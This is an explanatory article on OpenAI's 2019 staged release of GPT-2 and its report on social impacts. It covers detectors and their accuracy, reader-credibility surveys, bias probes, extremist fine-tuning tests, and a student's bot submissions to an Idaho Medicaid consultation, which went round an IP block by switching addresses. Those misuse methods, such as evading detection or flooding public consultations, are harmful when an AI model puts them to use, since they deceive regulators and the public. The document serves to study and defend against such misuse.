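# "Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models": OpenAI's 2019 report on the staged release of GPT-2

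## The report and the release it documents

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* is a 2019 report by OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Irene Solaiman was the lead author. The report covers GPT-2, a program that writes text, and the unusual way OpenAI released it. The company feared misuse, so it released four versions of the program over nine months, starting with the smallest and weakest, and looked for signs of benefit and harm between releases.

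The staged release departed from custom. Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, describes a field in which researchers routinely upload the models and code behind their papers so that others can check the results and build on them. In May 2019, OpenAI updated *Better language models and their implications*, the February post that had introduced GPT-2, with a promise that at the six-month mark it would share a fuller analysis of language models' effects on society and of its own reasoning about release. The report is that analysis, covering useful applications, misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text, and ending with advice for other laboratories.

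### What GPT-2 is

GPT-2 is a language model, meaning a program that learns to predict the next piece of text. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper on GPT-2, write the task as a standard identity of probability. If a text consists of the pieces s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, then

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

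Each factor is the probability of one piece given everything before it. A program that can estimate these factors can assign a probability to any text. It can also write text by picking a next piece according to the estimates, adding it, and repeating the procedure for as long as the user likes. GPT-2's pieces come from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 items, including whole words and fragments of words, and the model can use up to 1,024 pieces at a time.

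The estimates depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that it learns in training. These numbers are useless at first. The training software shows the model some real text, compares the model's prediction with the word that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. For GPT-2, it did this with about eight million web documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. Radford and colleagues gathered the pages by following links on the discussion site Reddit. They kept only links that had earned at least three points from other users, an easy-to-check sign that somebody had found the page interesting, or at least funny.

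A trained model's parameters, which researchers call its weights, are stored in a file. Anyone who has the file can run and alter the model without asking its maker. Unlike a website, which a company can shut down, the file can't be recalled once people have downloaded it, which is why OpenAI wanted to release GPT-2 in stages.

People steer the model with a prompt, a text that it continues. OpenAI's best-known example was a short news item about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued in the same style, named the species and introduced an expert, Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. Shevlane points out that the model had learned not only grammar but also what a scientist working in the Andes might plausibly be called. But it also gave the unicorns four horns. OpenAI chose its published samples by hand and acknowledged that a good one usually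 took a few tries. On subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half the attempts were reasonable. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

Fine-tuning gives more control over a model's output than a prompt does. It trains the finished model further on a narrower set of texts, which shifts the parameters towards that kind of writing. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that users could generate a review for a chosen product category and star rating. Someone could just as easily misuse such a tool to fill a shop's page with fake praise.

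Radford and colleagues trained the model in four sizes, and the larger ones predicted text better. On LAMBADA, a test where the model must supply the last word of a passage, the smallest model's accuracy was 46 percent, and the larger models reached 55, 60 and 63 percent in order of size. The gains shrank with each step, even though each model had at least twice as many parameters as the one before. OpenAI also treated size as a rough guide to danger, reasoning that a model that produces coherent text more easily is also easier to misuse.

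### The announcement of February 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published the smallest model, the code for producing text with it, and the technical paper. It kept back the three larger models, the training data and the training code. Its reason was that others might use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. OpenAI listed four misuses in particular:

- writing misleading news articles;
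- impersonating people online;
- automating abusive or faked posts on social media;
- automating spam and phishing, the fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money.

All four were conjectures, and OpenAI had no case of GPT-2 doing harm to report. It listed them next to hoped-for uses such as writing assistants and better speech recognition. The company called its decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some researchers could build the same model themselves, but it expected the decision to limit, at first, the number of organisations able to publish one and to give the field some time to discuss the consequences.

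OpenAI released the small model under a common open-source licence, which lets people do almost anything with the software, and added a sentence asking them to use GPT-2 responsibly and label its output. Shevlane doubts that this sentence created any enforceable duty and knows of no attempt to enforce it. Whatever protection there was came from OpenAI withholding the other models.

### Why OpenAI held the larger models back

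The fullest account of OpenAI's motives comes from Shevlane's interviews between 2019 and 2021 with 37 people in and around AI research, including some at the company. Most appear under pseudonyms. "Cameron", a senior member of OpenAI, recalled that staff played with GPT-2 during 2018 and wondered whether they had made "deep fakes for text", the written equivalent of doctored video. Some people urged the company not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron was in an airport generating false stories about Theresa May, then the British prime minister, and was startled by how good they had become. Cameron sent the samples to colleagues, noting how many attempts each had taken, and they became alarmed too.

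Fear of misuse was only part of the reason for the decision. Cameron also described the decision as symbolic, a way to take a stance against publishing everything by default, and "Robin", a member of OpenAI's policy team, likewise spoke of some symbolism. The thinking was that AI would progress quickly and publication habits would change slowly, so researchers would start too late if they practised restraint only once a model was truly dangerous. On this view, it was better to start with a model for which the caution might look silly.

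The idea of delaying or withholding AI research predated GPT-2. In early 2018 OpenAI staff and academics, many of them at Oxford and Cambridge, had written a report on the malicious use of AI in which they asked whether researchers should sometimes do this. In its charter, published soon afterwards, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing. One person who co-wrote the malicious-use report told Shevlane that on publication norms "talk is cheap". GPT-2 gave OpenAI a chance to put the idea into practice.

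OpenAI also had to consider a rival's work. In January 2019, researchers at Google described Transformer-XL, a design related to GPT-2's, and listed generating realistic, long articles among its exciting applications. Cameron and others concluded that somebody else would soon publish a system with the same ability and not discuss its risks, and they wanted to frame the subject first.

These recollections come from people with a stake in how the decision looks, and Shevlane did not take everything they said at face value. But they fit what OpenAI wrote at the time. Its February post gives both the danger of misuse and the need for new publication norms as reasons. The two aims call for different evidence. Whether the delay prevented harm depends on what spammers and propagandists would have done with the full model in February, while its effect on the field's habits depends on what other laboratories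 did next. The delay could have changed those habits even if GPT-2 itself was harmless.

### Four releases in nine months

The February post does not contain the term "staged release". OpenAI had published one small model and promised to discuss its strategy again in six months, which at first looked to Shevlane like a partial release that might stay partial. OpenAI first named staged release as its policy in the May update, and defined it as the gradual release of a family of models, with time after each stage to assess their properties and study the effects. The update also included a second policy of sharing the unreleased models privately with selected partners.

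The report also explained how OpenAI had decided to release the second model. Among other things, the company had considered how easily various users could get coherent text from each size of model, how much human help that took, how soon others would publish something similar, how people were already using the small model, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. It judged the second model riskier than the first but much less risky than the largest, and added that many others could already train an equally capable model. OpenAI said it remained uncertain about some of these factors. It gave no weights or thresholds for them, so outsiders could follow its reasoning but not recalculate the result.

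The four steps went as follows.

| 2019 | Parameters | Size as first stated | Published at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million | Technical paper; code for producing text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Samples from all four models; part of the training text; a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | First version of the report; a template agreement for sharing models |
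| November | 1.5 billion | 1,542 million | Second version of the report; a stronger detector |

The third column helps readers of the early literature, where "the 345M model" and "the 355M model" are the same model. OpenAI explained in a note to its public code that its original counts "were wrong due to an error". It also revised the largest model's count to 1,558 million in the August announcement, but kept calling it the 1.5 billion parameter model.

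In August OpenAI said it planned to publish the largest model within a few months, though a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could still change the plan. Release had become the default, whereas in February the company had needed a reason to release the full model.

### Two versions of the report, and four partners

The report exists in two versions. The first came out in August with the 774-million-parameter model and has eight authors. The second came out in November with the full 1.5-billion-parameter model and has fifteen, and those added include researchers from two of the outside partners. The November version contains new work on detecting the largest model's text. It also revises an earlier observation that the 774-million-parameter model sometimes wrote better than the largest one, because follow-up tests had found the larger model generally superior.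 Two appendices present partner research, one from the Middlebury Institute and one from Cornell.

OpenAI had named four partners in August and asked them to analyse both the 774 million parameter model and the full model, which was still unreleased. Cornell University was to study how susceptible people are to disinformation written by a language model. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain did this work, and their surveys are the report's main evidence on whether readers find GPT-2's text credible. The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was to explore how terrorists and extremists could misuse the model. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writings, and the report includes their results.

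Much less of the other two partners' work appears in the report. The University of Oregon was developing "bias probes", prompts that bring out a model's prejudices, but the examples of bias in the November version come from OpenAI's own tests. The University of Texas at Austin was to examine whether software can still recognise GPT-2's text after the model is fine-tuned on a specialised subject, and whether a detector that works on one language model also works on others. The report has no results from that project. Rodriguez, Hay and colleagues later studied a similar question, detection across technical fields, in *Cross-Domain Detection of GPT-2-Generated Technical Text* (2022). Solaiman and colleagues thank one of them, Ravi Srinivasan of the Texas university, for comments on drafts of the OpenAI report.

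Who did the research affects how far a reader can rely on the report, because OpenAI was describing its own decision. OpenAI could cite experiments run by outside researchers on credibility and extremist misuse. For bias it relied mostly on its own work, and for detection it combined its own experiments with research that other laboratories had already published.

### What OpenAI concluded in November

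OpenAI published the full model on 5 November 2019. By then other groups had released larger language models, which weakened the case for holding this one back. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a "test case" of a complete staged release. In its post, OpenAI listed five findings but explicitly described only the first as making it more inclined to release the model. That finding was that the largest model seemed hardly more convincing than the one already public.

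1. People find GPT-2's text convincing, and the full model's only marginally more so than that of the 774 million version.
2. Extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda.
3. Detection is difficult, and OpenAI's best detector, at about 95 percent, is not accurate enough to work alone.
4. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.
5. Language models have biases, and researchers need standards for studying them.

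## Tests of whether software and readers could spot GPT-2's text

If software can recognise machine-written text, a website can remove fake reviews and fabricated news, however fluent they are. Fakes also do little harm if readers find them unconvincing. How accurately software detects the text depends heavily on the rule for choosing each next word, which the person running GPT-2 controls.

### How a program chooses its next word

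At each step, GPT-2 gives a probability to every item in its vocabulary, and a sampling method picks one. Always aiming for the most probable text works badly. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, tried this with OpenAI's unicorn prompt, and GPT-2 got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. Picking at random in proportion to the probabilities also worked badly, turning the unicorns into cattle that say "Lunch, marge." Each unlikely word has only a tiny chance of being picked, but there are tens of thousands of them, so together they come up often enough to make the text incoherent.

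There are three common ways to get something in between.

- **Temperature** changes how strongly the program favours likely words. The model computes a raw score u for each item, and the software divides the scores by a number t before turning them into probabilities: p(i) = exp(uᵢ/t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/t). At t = 1 the model's own probabilities stay as they are. A lower t shifts the choice towards the likeliest words.
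- **Top-k sampling** keeps only the k likeliest items, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and picks among them. With k = 40, the forty-first word has no chance.
- **Nucleus sampling**, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of items whose probabilities add up to at least p. The set shrinks to a few words when the next one is nearly certain and grows to hundreds when many would do.

Nucleus sampling makes generated text read better by excluding unlikely words, but it also leaves a detectable pattern, because people do use unlikely words now and then. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for this. If each word of a human text has probability p of falling inside the nucleus, the set of likely words to which the program is always restricted, the chance that all n words do is pⁿ. For p = 0.96 and a text of 200 words, that is about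 1 in 3,500.

### Three kinds of detector

"Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models" discusses three kinds of detector. OpenAI tested them on equal numbers of human-written and machine-generated texts, so guessing would score 50 percent.

The simplest detection software counts words. OpenAI's version records how often each word and each pair of neighbouring words occurs in a text, giving less weight to those common in most texts. It then learns from labelled examples which words and pairs suggest that a machine wrote the text. Clark, Radford and Wu of OpenAI published its accuracy for each size of GPT-2.

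| GPT-2 parameters | Accuracy at temperature 1 | Accuracy with top-k 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 88% | 97% |
| 355 million | 89% | 95% |
| 774 million | 77% | 94% |
| 1.5 billion | 74% | 93% |

Text from larger models was harder to detect, and text generated with top-k sampling was much easier to detect than text generated at temperature 1. Shorter texts were also harder to detect, with accuracy about 15 percent lower at 500 characters, roughly a long paragraph. This makes fake social media posts difficult to catch, since most are even shorter.

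A zero-shot detector needs no training of its own. It uses GPT-2 to calculate the total probability of the words in a text, and flags the text if the total passes a threshold. With the largest GPT-2 model, this method detected text generated with top-k sampling with 83 to 85 percent accuracy, which was worse than a detector based on word counts. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews but still used the original model to detect the output, accuracy fell to 76 percent. A spammer who wanted convincing reviews would fine-tune the model anyway, which would also make the reviews harder to detect.

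OpenAI got its best detection results by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a Facebook language model that learns by filling in missing words and isn't built to write text. OpenAI trained it to distinguish the largest GPT-2's output from the web pages in GPT-2's training collection. The detector was right about 95 percent of the time, although even its bigger version had less than a quarter as many parameters as the largest GPT-2. The human-written text in the test came from web pages that Reddit users had liked, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on student essays.

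### What the early releases could teach a detector

The smaller models only partly helped people build detectors for the larger ones. OpenAI trained RoBERTa to detect text from one size of GPT-2 and tested it on text from the others. Detectors trained on a large model's text also worked on text from smaller models, but those trained on a small model's text were less accurate on text from larger models. With nucleus sampling, a detector trained on the smallest model's text was about 79 percent accurate on the largest model's text, compared with 96 percent for one trained on the largest model's own text.

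A detector trained on text from the model released in February would have got about one text in five wrong once the full model came out. Training on the 774 million parameter model, released in August, gave 95.7 percent accuracy, nearly as good as training on the largest. At temperature 1, the word-counting detector did as well on the second model as on the first. Its accuracy dropped only with the third, so anyone extrapolating from the models public in May would not have expected it.

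OpenAI had partly solved this problem in May by publishing samples from all four models, which let outsiders train a detector on the largest model's text without having the model. But the samples covered only the sampling methods OpenAI had chosen. A RoBERTa detector trained on top-k text from the largest model scored about 50 percent, no better than chance, on text the same model generated at temperature 1. OpenAI found that training on a mixture of sampling methods made detection more reliable, and it expected detection to get harder as models grew.

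Zellers and colleagues gave a different reason to want the large model itself. They built Grover, a news-writing model with the same design as GPT-2, and argued that the best detector of Grover's articles was Grover. They trained each detector on 5,000 Grover articles and 5,000 human ones. The largest Grover recognised articles by a model of its own size 92 percent of the time. Much of its lead over the other detectors came from its size, but Grover also did better than detectors of similar size. Among those with roughly 350 million parameters, Grover scored 80 percent against the largest Grover's articles, GPT-2 scored 70, and BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, scored 68. Zellers and colleagues suggest that this is because a generator has the best estimate of where its own sampling cuts off unlikely words.

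OpenAI's success with RoBERTa counts against the Grover claim, since RoBERTa is not a generator. *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (2022) treats the findings with RoBERTa as contradicting that claim. The conflict is less direct, because Zellers and colleagues tested BERT rather than RoBERTa, and only on news. But in one of their own tests, a detector trained on Grover's articles recognised news by the largest GPT-2 model 96 percent of the time, so a detector evidently doesn't need to be the model that wrote the text, as a strict reading of the claim would require.

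The Grover team argues for openness partly on the grounds that if a generator is its own best detector, a company that withholds it also withholds the best defence. But if a freely available model can detect the text as well after seeing enough samples, the company can help defenders by publishing samples without releasing the weights. OpenAI's results favour the second view, as long as the samples cover the methods that attackers use.

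### Why 95 percent is not enough

The 95 percent accuracy comes from a test in which half the texts were fake. On most websites the share would be much smaller, so more of the flagged texts would be human-written. Suppose that a site receives 10,000 posts, of which 100 are synthetic, and that its detector is right 95 percent of the time on each kind. It flags 95 of the synthetic posts, but it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 9,900 human posts, which makes 495 false positives. Only 16 percent of the 590 flagged posts are synthetic, so a moderator who deleted them all would remove about five human posts for every synthetic one.

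On the same site, a detector that is right 99.9 percent of the time would flag nearly all the synthetic posts and about 10 human ones, so 91 percent of its flags would be correct. At 99.99 percent, it would flag about one human post, and 99 percent of its flags would be correct. In August, OpenAI wrote that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99 percent on many kinds of generated text, while detectors at the time reached the low to mid-90s.

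A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes a detector makes. A detector might catch only 20 of the 100 synthetic posts but wrongly flag just one human post in a thousand. It would score only 60 percent on a test with equal numbers of each kind. On the website, though, two-thirds of its flags would be correct, four times the share for the 95 percent detector. The Middlebury researchers saw some promise in this pattern when they tried Grover's detector on extremist texts. OpenAI likewise wanted a detector that catches a significant fraction of the fakes with very few false positives, which describes the goal better than overall accuracy does.

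OpenAI proposed combining detectors with human judgment and metadata (information about a post other than its words). Solaiman and colleagues mention how long an account took to write a text, how many accounts share an internet address, and who is connected to whom. Large platforms already used such signals against spam written by people. By the arithmetic above, if metadata narrows the search to a group of accounts where half the posts are synthetic, the 95 percent detector's flags are correct 95 percent of the time. Solaiman and colleagues don't consider metadata a complete solution. It is least useful where someone submits a single text, such as a job application, because there is no pattern of behaviour to examine.

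### Readers with and without help

With GLTR, a tool from Harvard and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, a person decides whether a text is machine-written. The tool runs the text through the smallest GPT-2 and colours each word by its rank among the model's predictions: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for the rest. Human writing has plenty of red and purple. When GLTR's developers tested the unicorn story that OpenAI generated with GPT-2, they found no purple and very little red.

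Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) tested GLTR on 35 students in a university course on language processing. The students judged five texts without the colours and, after a short tutorial, five with them, and had 90 seconds for the task. Their accuracy rose from 54 to 72 percent. The tool probably helped, but the coloured round always came second, so some of the gain may have come from the tutorial or from practice. Three of every five texts were machine-written, so a student who answered "fake" every time would have scored 60 percent. The tool relies on the generated text avoiding unlikely words and coming from a model similar to the one doing the checking. It performs worse on text from models other than GPT-2 and BERT, according to *DeepTrust* (2022).

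Solaiman and colleagues cite work by Daphne Ippolito and others in which people found text from top-k sampling significantly harder to spot than text from nucleus sampling or temperature 1. Software detects top-k text more easily, so an attacker who removes odd words to fool readers also makes the text easier for software to spot. In the same work, paid online workers did about as well as chance, but university students who had first gone through several examples together did much better.

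### The Cornell surveys

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believe GPT-2's stories, rather than whether they can tell that a machine wrote them. Their first survey, described in a Foreign Affairs article that also appeared in Majalla as *Not Your Father’s Bots*, imitated a propagandist with time to choose good material. They gave the public version of GPT-2 the first two paragraphs of a New York Times story about a seized North Korean cargo ship, had it write 20 continuations, and picked the three most convincing. About 500 people read the real opening, followed by either one of these texts or the rest of the real article.

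Among people who read the real article, 83 percent found it credible. For the three synthetic versions, the share ranged from 58 to 72 percent. In August, OpenAI reported the 72 and 83 percent figures, but not the 58 percent one, and said that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

The selected stories still had plain errors, as the *Appendix* (2020) to the team's later journal article shows. One story made Congressman Ted Lieu the chairman of a trade committee that doesn't exist. Another explained "DPRK", the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times* says that readers can notice such dubious details and still conclude that a story is authentic. The genuine opening paragraphs may partly explain this. The researchers designed the test this way because they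 expected propagandists to write the central lie themselves and use GPT-2 for the padding.

The survey behind OpenAI's November decision no longer used stories picked by people. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of the same Times article, and a simple program removed advertisements and unfinished endings. About 200 people per model each read a different story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The mean scores were 6.07 for the 355 million parameter model, 6.72 for the 774 million parameter model and 6.91 for the largest.

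These scores can't be compared with the August percentages, because the 72 percent is the share of readers who found one hand-picked story credible, while 6.91 is an average rating of stories that weren't hand-picked. The later survey also included no real article, so it ranks the sizes of GPT-2 but doesn't show how close the largest came to a newspaper's credibility.

The largest model scored only 0.19 points higher than the next largest, so OpenAI concluded that releasing it would add little to what people could already do. The data are consistent with that conclusion. The difference in means wasn't statistically significant, and a later comparison of the full spread of scores in the *Appendix* found no detectable difference either (p = 0.956). But a difference may exist that 400 readers were too few to detect, and Kreps and McCain expected the gap to become significant with more respondents.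 An attacker would also care more about the best stories than the average one. Nineteen readers gave the largest model full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the next largest, though that difference could easily be chance.

Every story was also based on one article about one ship. The largest model might have a bigger advantage in product reviews or longer texts, and the survey didn't measure how much labour it saves. The survey therefore supports only the claim that, on this subject, the last release made unedited stories at most slightly more believable. The largest increase in credibility, 0.65 points, came between the 355 million and 774 million parameter models, but the survey that measured it took place in October, two months after OpenAI had released the 774 million model, which was too late to inform that release.

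### Later evidence

The Cornell work was published as a journal article, *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), which covers three experiments. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* concludes that people are largely unable to tell GPT-2's news from human news, and that political allegiance affects which stories they find credible. It also reports that reading the stories did little to change people's policy views. This last result weakens the argument that credible generated news is dangerous, at least after a single exposure. The third author, Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI and had co-written the OpenAI report, so the published version isn't purely outside research. The article discloses this and says that Kreps paid for the research from personal research funds.

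Detection software can now score higher than OpenAI's did, but the evidence still doesn't justify relying on it alone. OpenAI's released detector is meant to determine whether GPT-2 wrote a text, according to Microsoft Azure's *RoBERTa base OpenAI Detector*, so it can't be relied on for text from newer models. A more recent detector, described in *TF-IDF Logistic Regression AI-Text Detector* by a developer who publishes as rasbt, uses the same word-counting approach as OpenAI's simplest detector. It scored 98.17 percent on a newer collection of human and AI texts. That figure comes from cross-validation, which trains on one part of a collection and tests on another, so it doesn't show how the detector would handle an unfamiliar model or subject. Even if the detector correctly classified 98.17 percent of both human and AI texts everywhere, only about 35 percent of its flags would be correct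 on the website with 100 synthetic posts in 10,000.

Readers sometimes prefer AI-written text to the human version. In 2019, the best of Kreps and McCain's synthetic stories came 11 points behind the real article. But *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech* (Dolan, July 2026) reported on a PLOS One study in which people rated AI-written debate answers as more authentic and relevant than politicians' real answers. The study concerns credibility, and people who find an answer authentic may still be able to spot its origin if asked, though few people read the news with that question in mind.

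## Probes for bias, a test with extremist texts, and the search for real misuse

The danger of GPT-2 depended on how convincing its text was, but also on what it tended to write and what people did with it. OpenAI tested the model for bias and searched online forums for people misusing it, while the Middlebury researchers tried to make it write propaganda.

### The bias probes

A bias probe is a fixed opening phrase that a model continues many times, so that researchers can count what it tends to write. OpenAI's staff had GPT-2 continue each phrase at least 100 times and sorted the continuations by hand. For "The criminal was", they noted whether each continuation described a man or a woman, or left the gender open. This takes some judgment, because a sentence can mention a man who isn't the criminal. They ran the probes on the 774 million parameter model and compared the results with the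 full model's. Solaiman and colleagues report these patterns:

- When a continuation of "The criminal was" gave a gender, it was usually male.
- Rape victims were female in every continuation that gave a gender. Mugging victims were more often male, though many continuations left the gender open.
- In police descriptions of a suspect, GPT-2 used the word "black" more often than "white". OpenAI counted only those two words, which leaves out terms such as "African-American".
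- Most answers to "Who is God?" didn't belong to a particular religion, but those that did were mostly Christian.
- When the prompt was in a non-Latin script, the 774 million parameter model mostly continued in English. The full model was more likely to stay in the language of the prompt.

The probes show which associations GPT-2 learned, but not whether it exaggerates them. Most people convicted of violent crimes are men, and news reports reflect this, so a program that predicts news text will too. To check for exaggeration, OpenAI would have had to count the same associations in the training text. Differently worded prompts might also give different results.

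How much a biased association matters depends on how the model is used. A novelist can ignore a stereotyped suggestion, but the same tendency could do damage in software that summarises police reports. Solaiman and colleagues point out that biased output can also be useful to researchers studying the attitudes in a model's training text.

### What 100 continuations can reveal

A sample of 100 is enough to show a strong tendency. If GPT-2 were equally likely to describe a man or a woman, 100 continuations that give a gender would include 60 or more men only about 3 percent of the time, so a bigger imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance.

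Comparing two models is harder, because chance affects both counts. Suppose that each model describes a man in a share p of its continuations, and that researchers collect n continuations from each. The standard error, which measures how far apart the two observed shares will typically be by chance, is

√(2p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.5 and n = 100, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 times the standard error, or about 14 points here. If one model described a man 50 times in 100 and the other 60 times, the difference would not be significant. Even a true difference of 14 points would go undetected about half the time.

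The threshold is lower when the shares are extreme, about 6 points if both models are near 95 percent. It is higher when many continuations are neutral. If only 40 out of 100 give a gender, two models with nearly even splits must differ by about 22 points.

Solaiman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two largest models on gender, race or religion. Samples of this size can rule out only large differences, so the full model could still have been noticeably more or less biased than the 774-million-parameter version. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference near an even split, OpenAI would have had to sort by hand nearly 1,600 continuations from each model for every phrase.

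OpenAI presented the probes as only a start. Solaiman and colleagues call them examples and say that the categories they chose are no more important than others.

OpenAI used the findings in GPT-2's model card, a short document describing a model's intended uses and possible failures. The card, as quoted on Hugging Face's *gpt2 medium* page, lists AI researchers and practitioners as the main intended users, and writing assistance, creative writing and games as likely secondary uses. OpenAI didn't support uses that need the text to be true. It also advised against putting GPT-2 into systems that interact with people until someone had studied the biases relevant to that use.

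According to the card, as reproduced on AlphaNeural's *gpt2 xl* page, the lack of a significant difference between the two largest models implies that all versions need similar caution. The test can't establish that, because it was too small to show that those two models were equally biased and didn't compare the two smaller ones. The advice is still reasonable, because Solaiman and colleagues saw biases in the smaller models too.

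### Fine-tuning GPT-2 on extremist texts

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned four versions of GPT-2, each on writings from a different ideology: white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism or anarchism. They checked whether each version kept to its ideology by examining the characteristic vocabulary of its output and whether the texts clustered around the expected topics. The versions were consistent enough for the researchers to conclude that extremists could use GPT-2 to generate propaganda.

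These measures show that the output resembled its sources, but not whether it would persuade anyone. The researchers didn't test the propaganda on readers, who might have found it dull or incoherent. Extremists already had plenty of human-written propaganda, but GPT-2 could add a large supply of new texts, which a website can't block by matching them against known ones.

The researchers also ran a small test of whether software could recognise this output, using the detector from Grover, a news-writing model. The detector, which had not been trained on extremist texts, missed most of the synthetic ones but rarely labelled a human text as synthetic. OpenAI concluded that detectors with low accuracy could still give experts reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was generating text.

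This works because a propagandist usually publishes more than one text. The detector in the earlier example catches 20 percent of synthetic texts and wrongly flags one human text in a thousand. If a moderator investigates any account with at least three flags among its last 50 posts, the chance of being investigated is more than 99 percent for an account that posts only synthetic text and about 1 in 50,000 for a person who writes their own posts. Once the moderator has found a propagandist's account, its contacts and internet address may lead to others.

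The calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, but they may not be. If a person's style causes the detector to misclassify one text, it will probably misclassify others by the same person. This is a particular concern with human-written extremist text, which can be repetitive and formulaic. The Middlebury test was too small to show how often this happens, so its result is a reason to investigate an account rather than to close it.

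### The search for misuse in public forums

To find out whether anyone was actually misusing GPT-2, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It also consulted security experts and talked to policymakers in defence and intelligence. Solaiman and colleagues divide the people who might misuse the model into three tiers:

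1. People with little skill and few resources, who may have an ideological motive or simply be curious.
2. People with moderate programming skills who could build a malicious product, such as a tool for spamming websites.
3. "Advanced persistent threats", a security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those that states sponsor.

Solaiman and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, as an example of how even unskilled people can cause trouble. Users sent Tay offensive messages until it posted offensive messages itself, and Microsoft took it down. In the second tier, programmers had already connected GPT-2 to Reddit and to the chat service Discord and shared their code. Solaiman and colleagues saw a high potential for misuse in these tools but little immediate risk.

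OpenAI found some people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but the discussion had declined by the time of the second release in May. Those involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and OpenAI attributed their interest to the press coverage in February. It found only a few explicit plans, no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse.

This is decent evidence about the first two tiers, whose members often organise in public, but weak evidence about states and skilled criminals, who have no reason to discuss their plans on an open forum. Solaiman and colleagues concede this. They considered advanced groups most likely to have both the resources and the motivation to misuse GPT-2, but wrote that OpenAI couldn't devote significant resources to fighting them. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

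While OpenAI was monitoring the forums, the public had only the smaller models, so a lack of misuse couldn't show what people would do with the full model. Successful misuse might also have gone unnoticed, since neither readers nor software could reliably identify machine-generated text.

The Middlebury experiment showed that it was possible to produce propaganda with GPT-2, but it did not measure how many extremists would do so. Forum monitoring addressed that question, but only for people who talk in public. OpenAI's phrase "no strong evidence of misuse" is accurate, but much weaker than saying that nobody misused the model.

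### GPT-2 in a government consultation

A student soon used GPT-2 to submit comments to a real government website. American federal agencies must consider public comments on many proposed rules, and most accept them online. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* describes submissions to a consultation on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes.

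Weiss fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model on comments from earlier Medicaid consultations in 17 states and used it to generate 179,034 comments. Weiss read about 2,000 and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant. Some made legal or financial arguments, and others described invented experiences. One was written as if by a social worker with 35 years in the job.

Between 26 and 30 October 2019, a program on an old laptop submitted all the synthetic comments. The website seemed to block the laptop's internet address after 897 comments, but the program switched to addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt and met no further obstacles. The synthetic comments made up 55.3 percent of the 1,810 the agency received. Weiss had marked each one with a hidden tag, and he withdrew them all when the consultation closed.

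Weiss then asked paid online workers to distinguish 50 of the synthetic comments from 50 others. To qualify, they had to classify at least five of six easy examples correctly, and 90 of the 198 failed. The 108 who passed were right 49.6 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Weiss had discarded the worse half of the comments he read, so the result overstates the quality of GPT-2's raw output. But a real attacker would do the same, and Weiss found that it took little time.

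Fake comments predate GPT-2. Weiss cites a 2017 consultation on internet regulation in which 96 percent of 22 million comments showed signs of search-and-replace software, which swaps synonyms in a template. Researchers could identify these comments afterwards because they shared the same structure. GPT-2 made every comment different, which removed that clue.

The experiment is stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration because the comments got into a working government system. It also needed little expertise. Weiss told the Harvard Gazette that he was a "very novice coder" (*Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments*, 2020). He didn't need a large model either. The smallest had been public since February, so withholding the others couldn't have prevented the experiment. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, might have done more, and Weiss recommended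 adding one.

OpenAI published its conclusion about misuse six days after the last of these comments. Searching forums would probably not have revealed the experiment, because Weiss used public code and needed no collaborators. A malicious person could have done the same and left the comments in place.

### Misuse of later models

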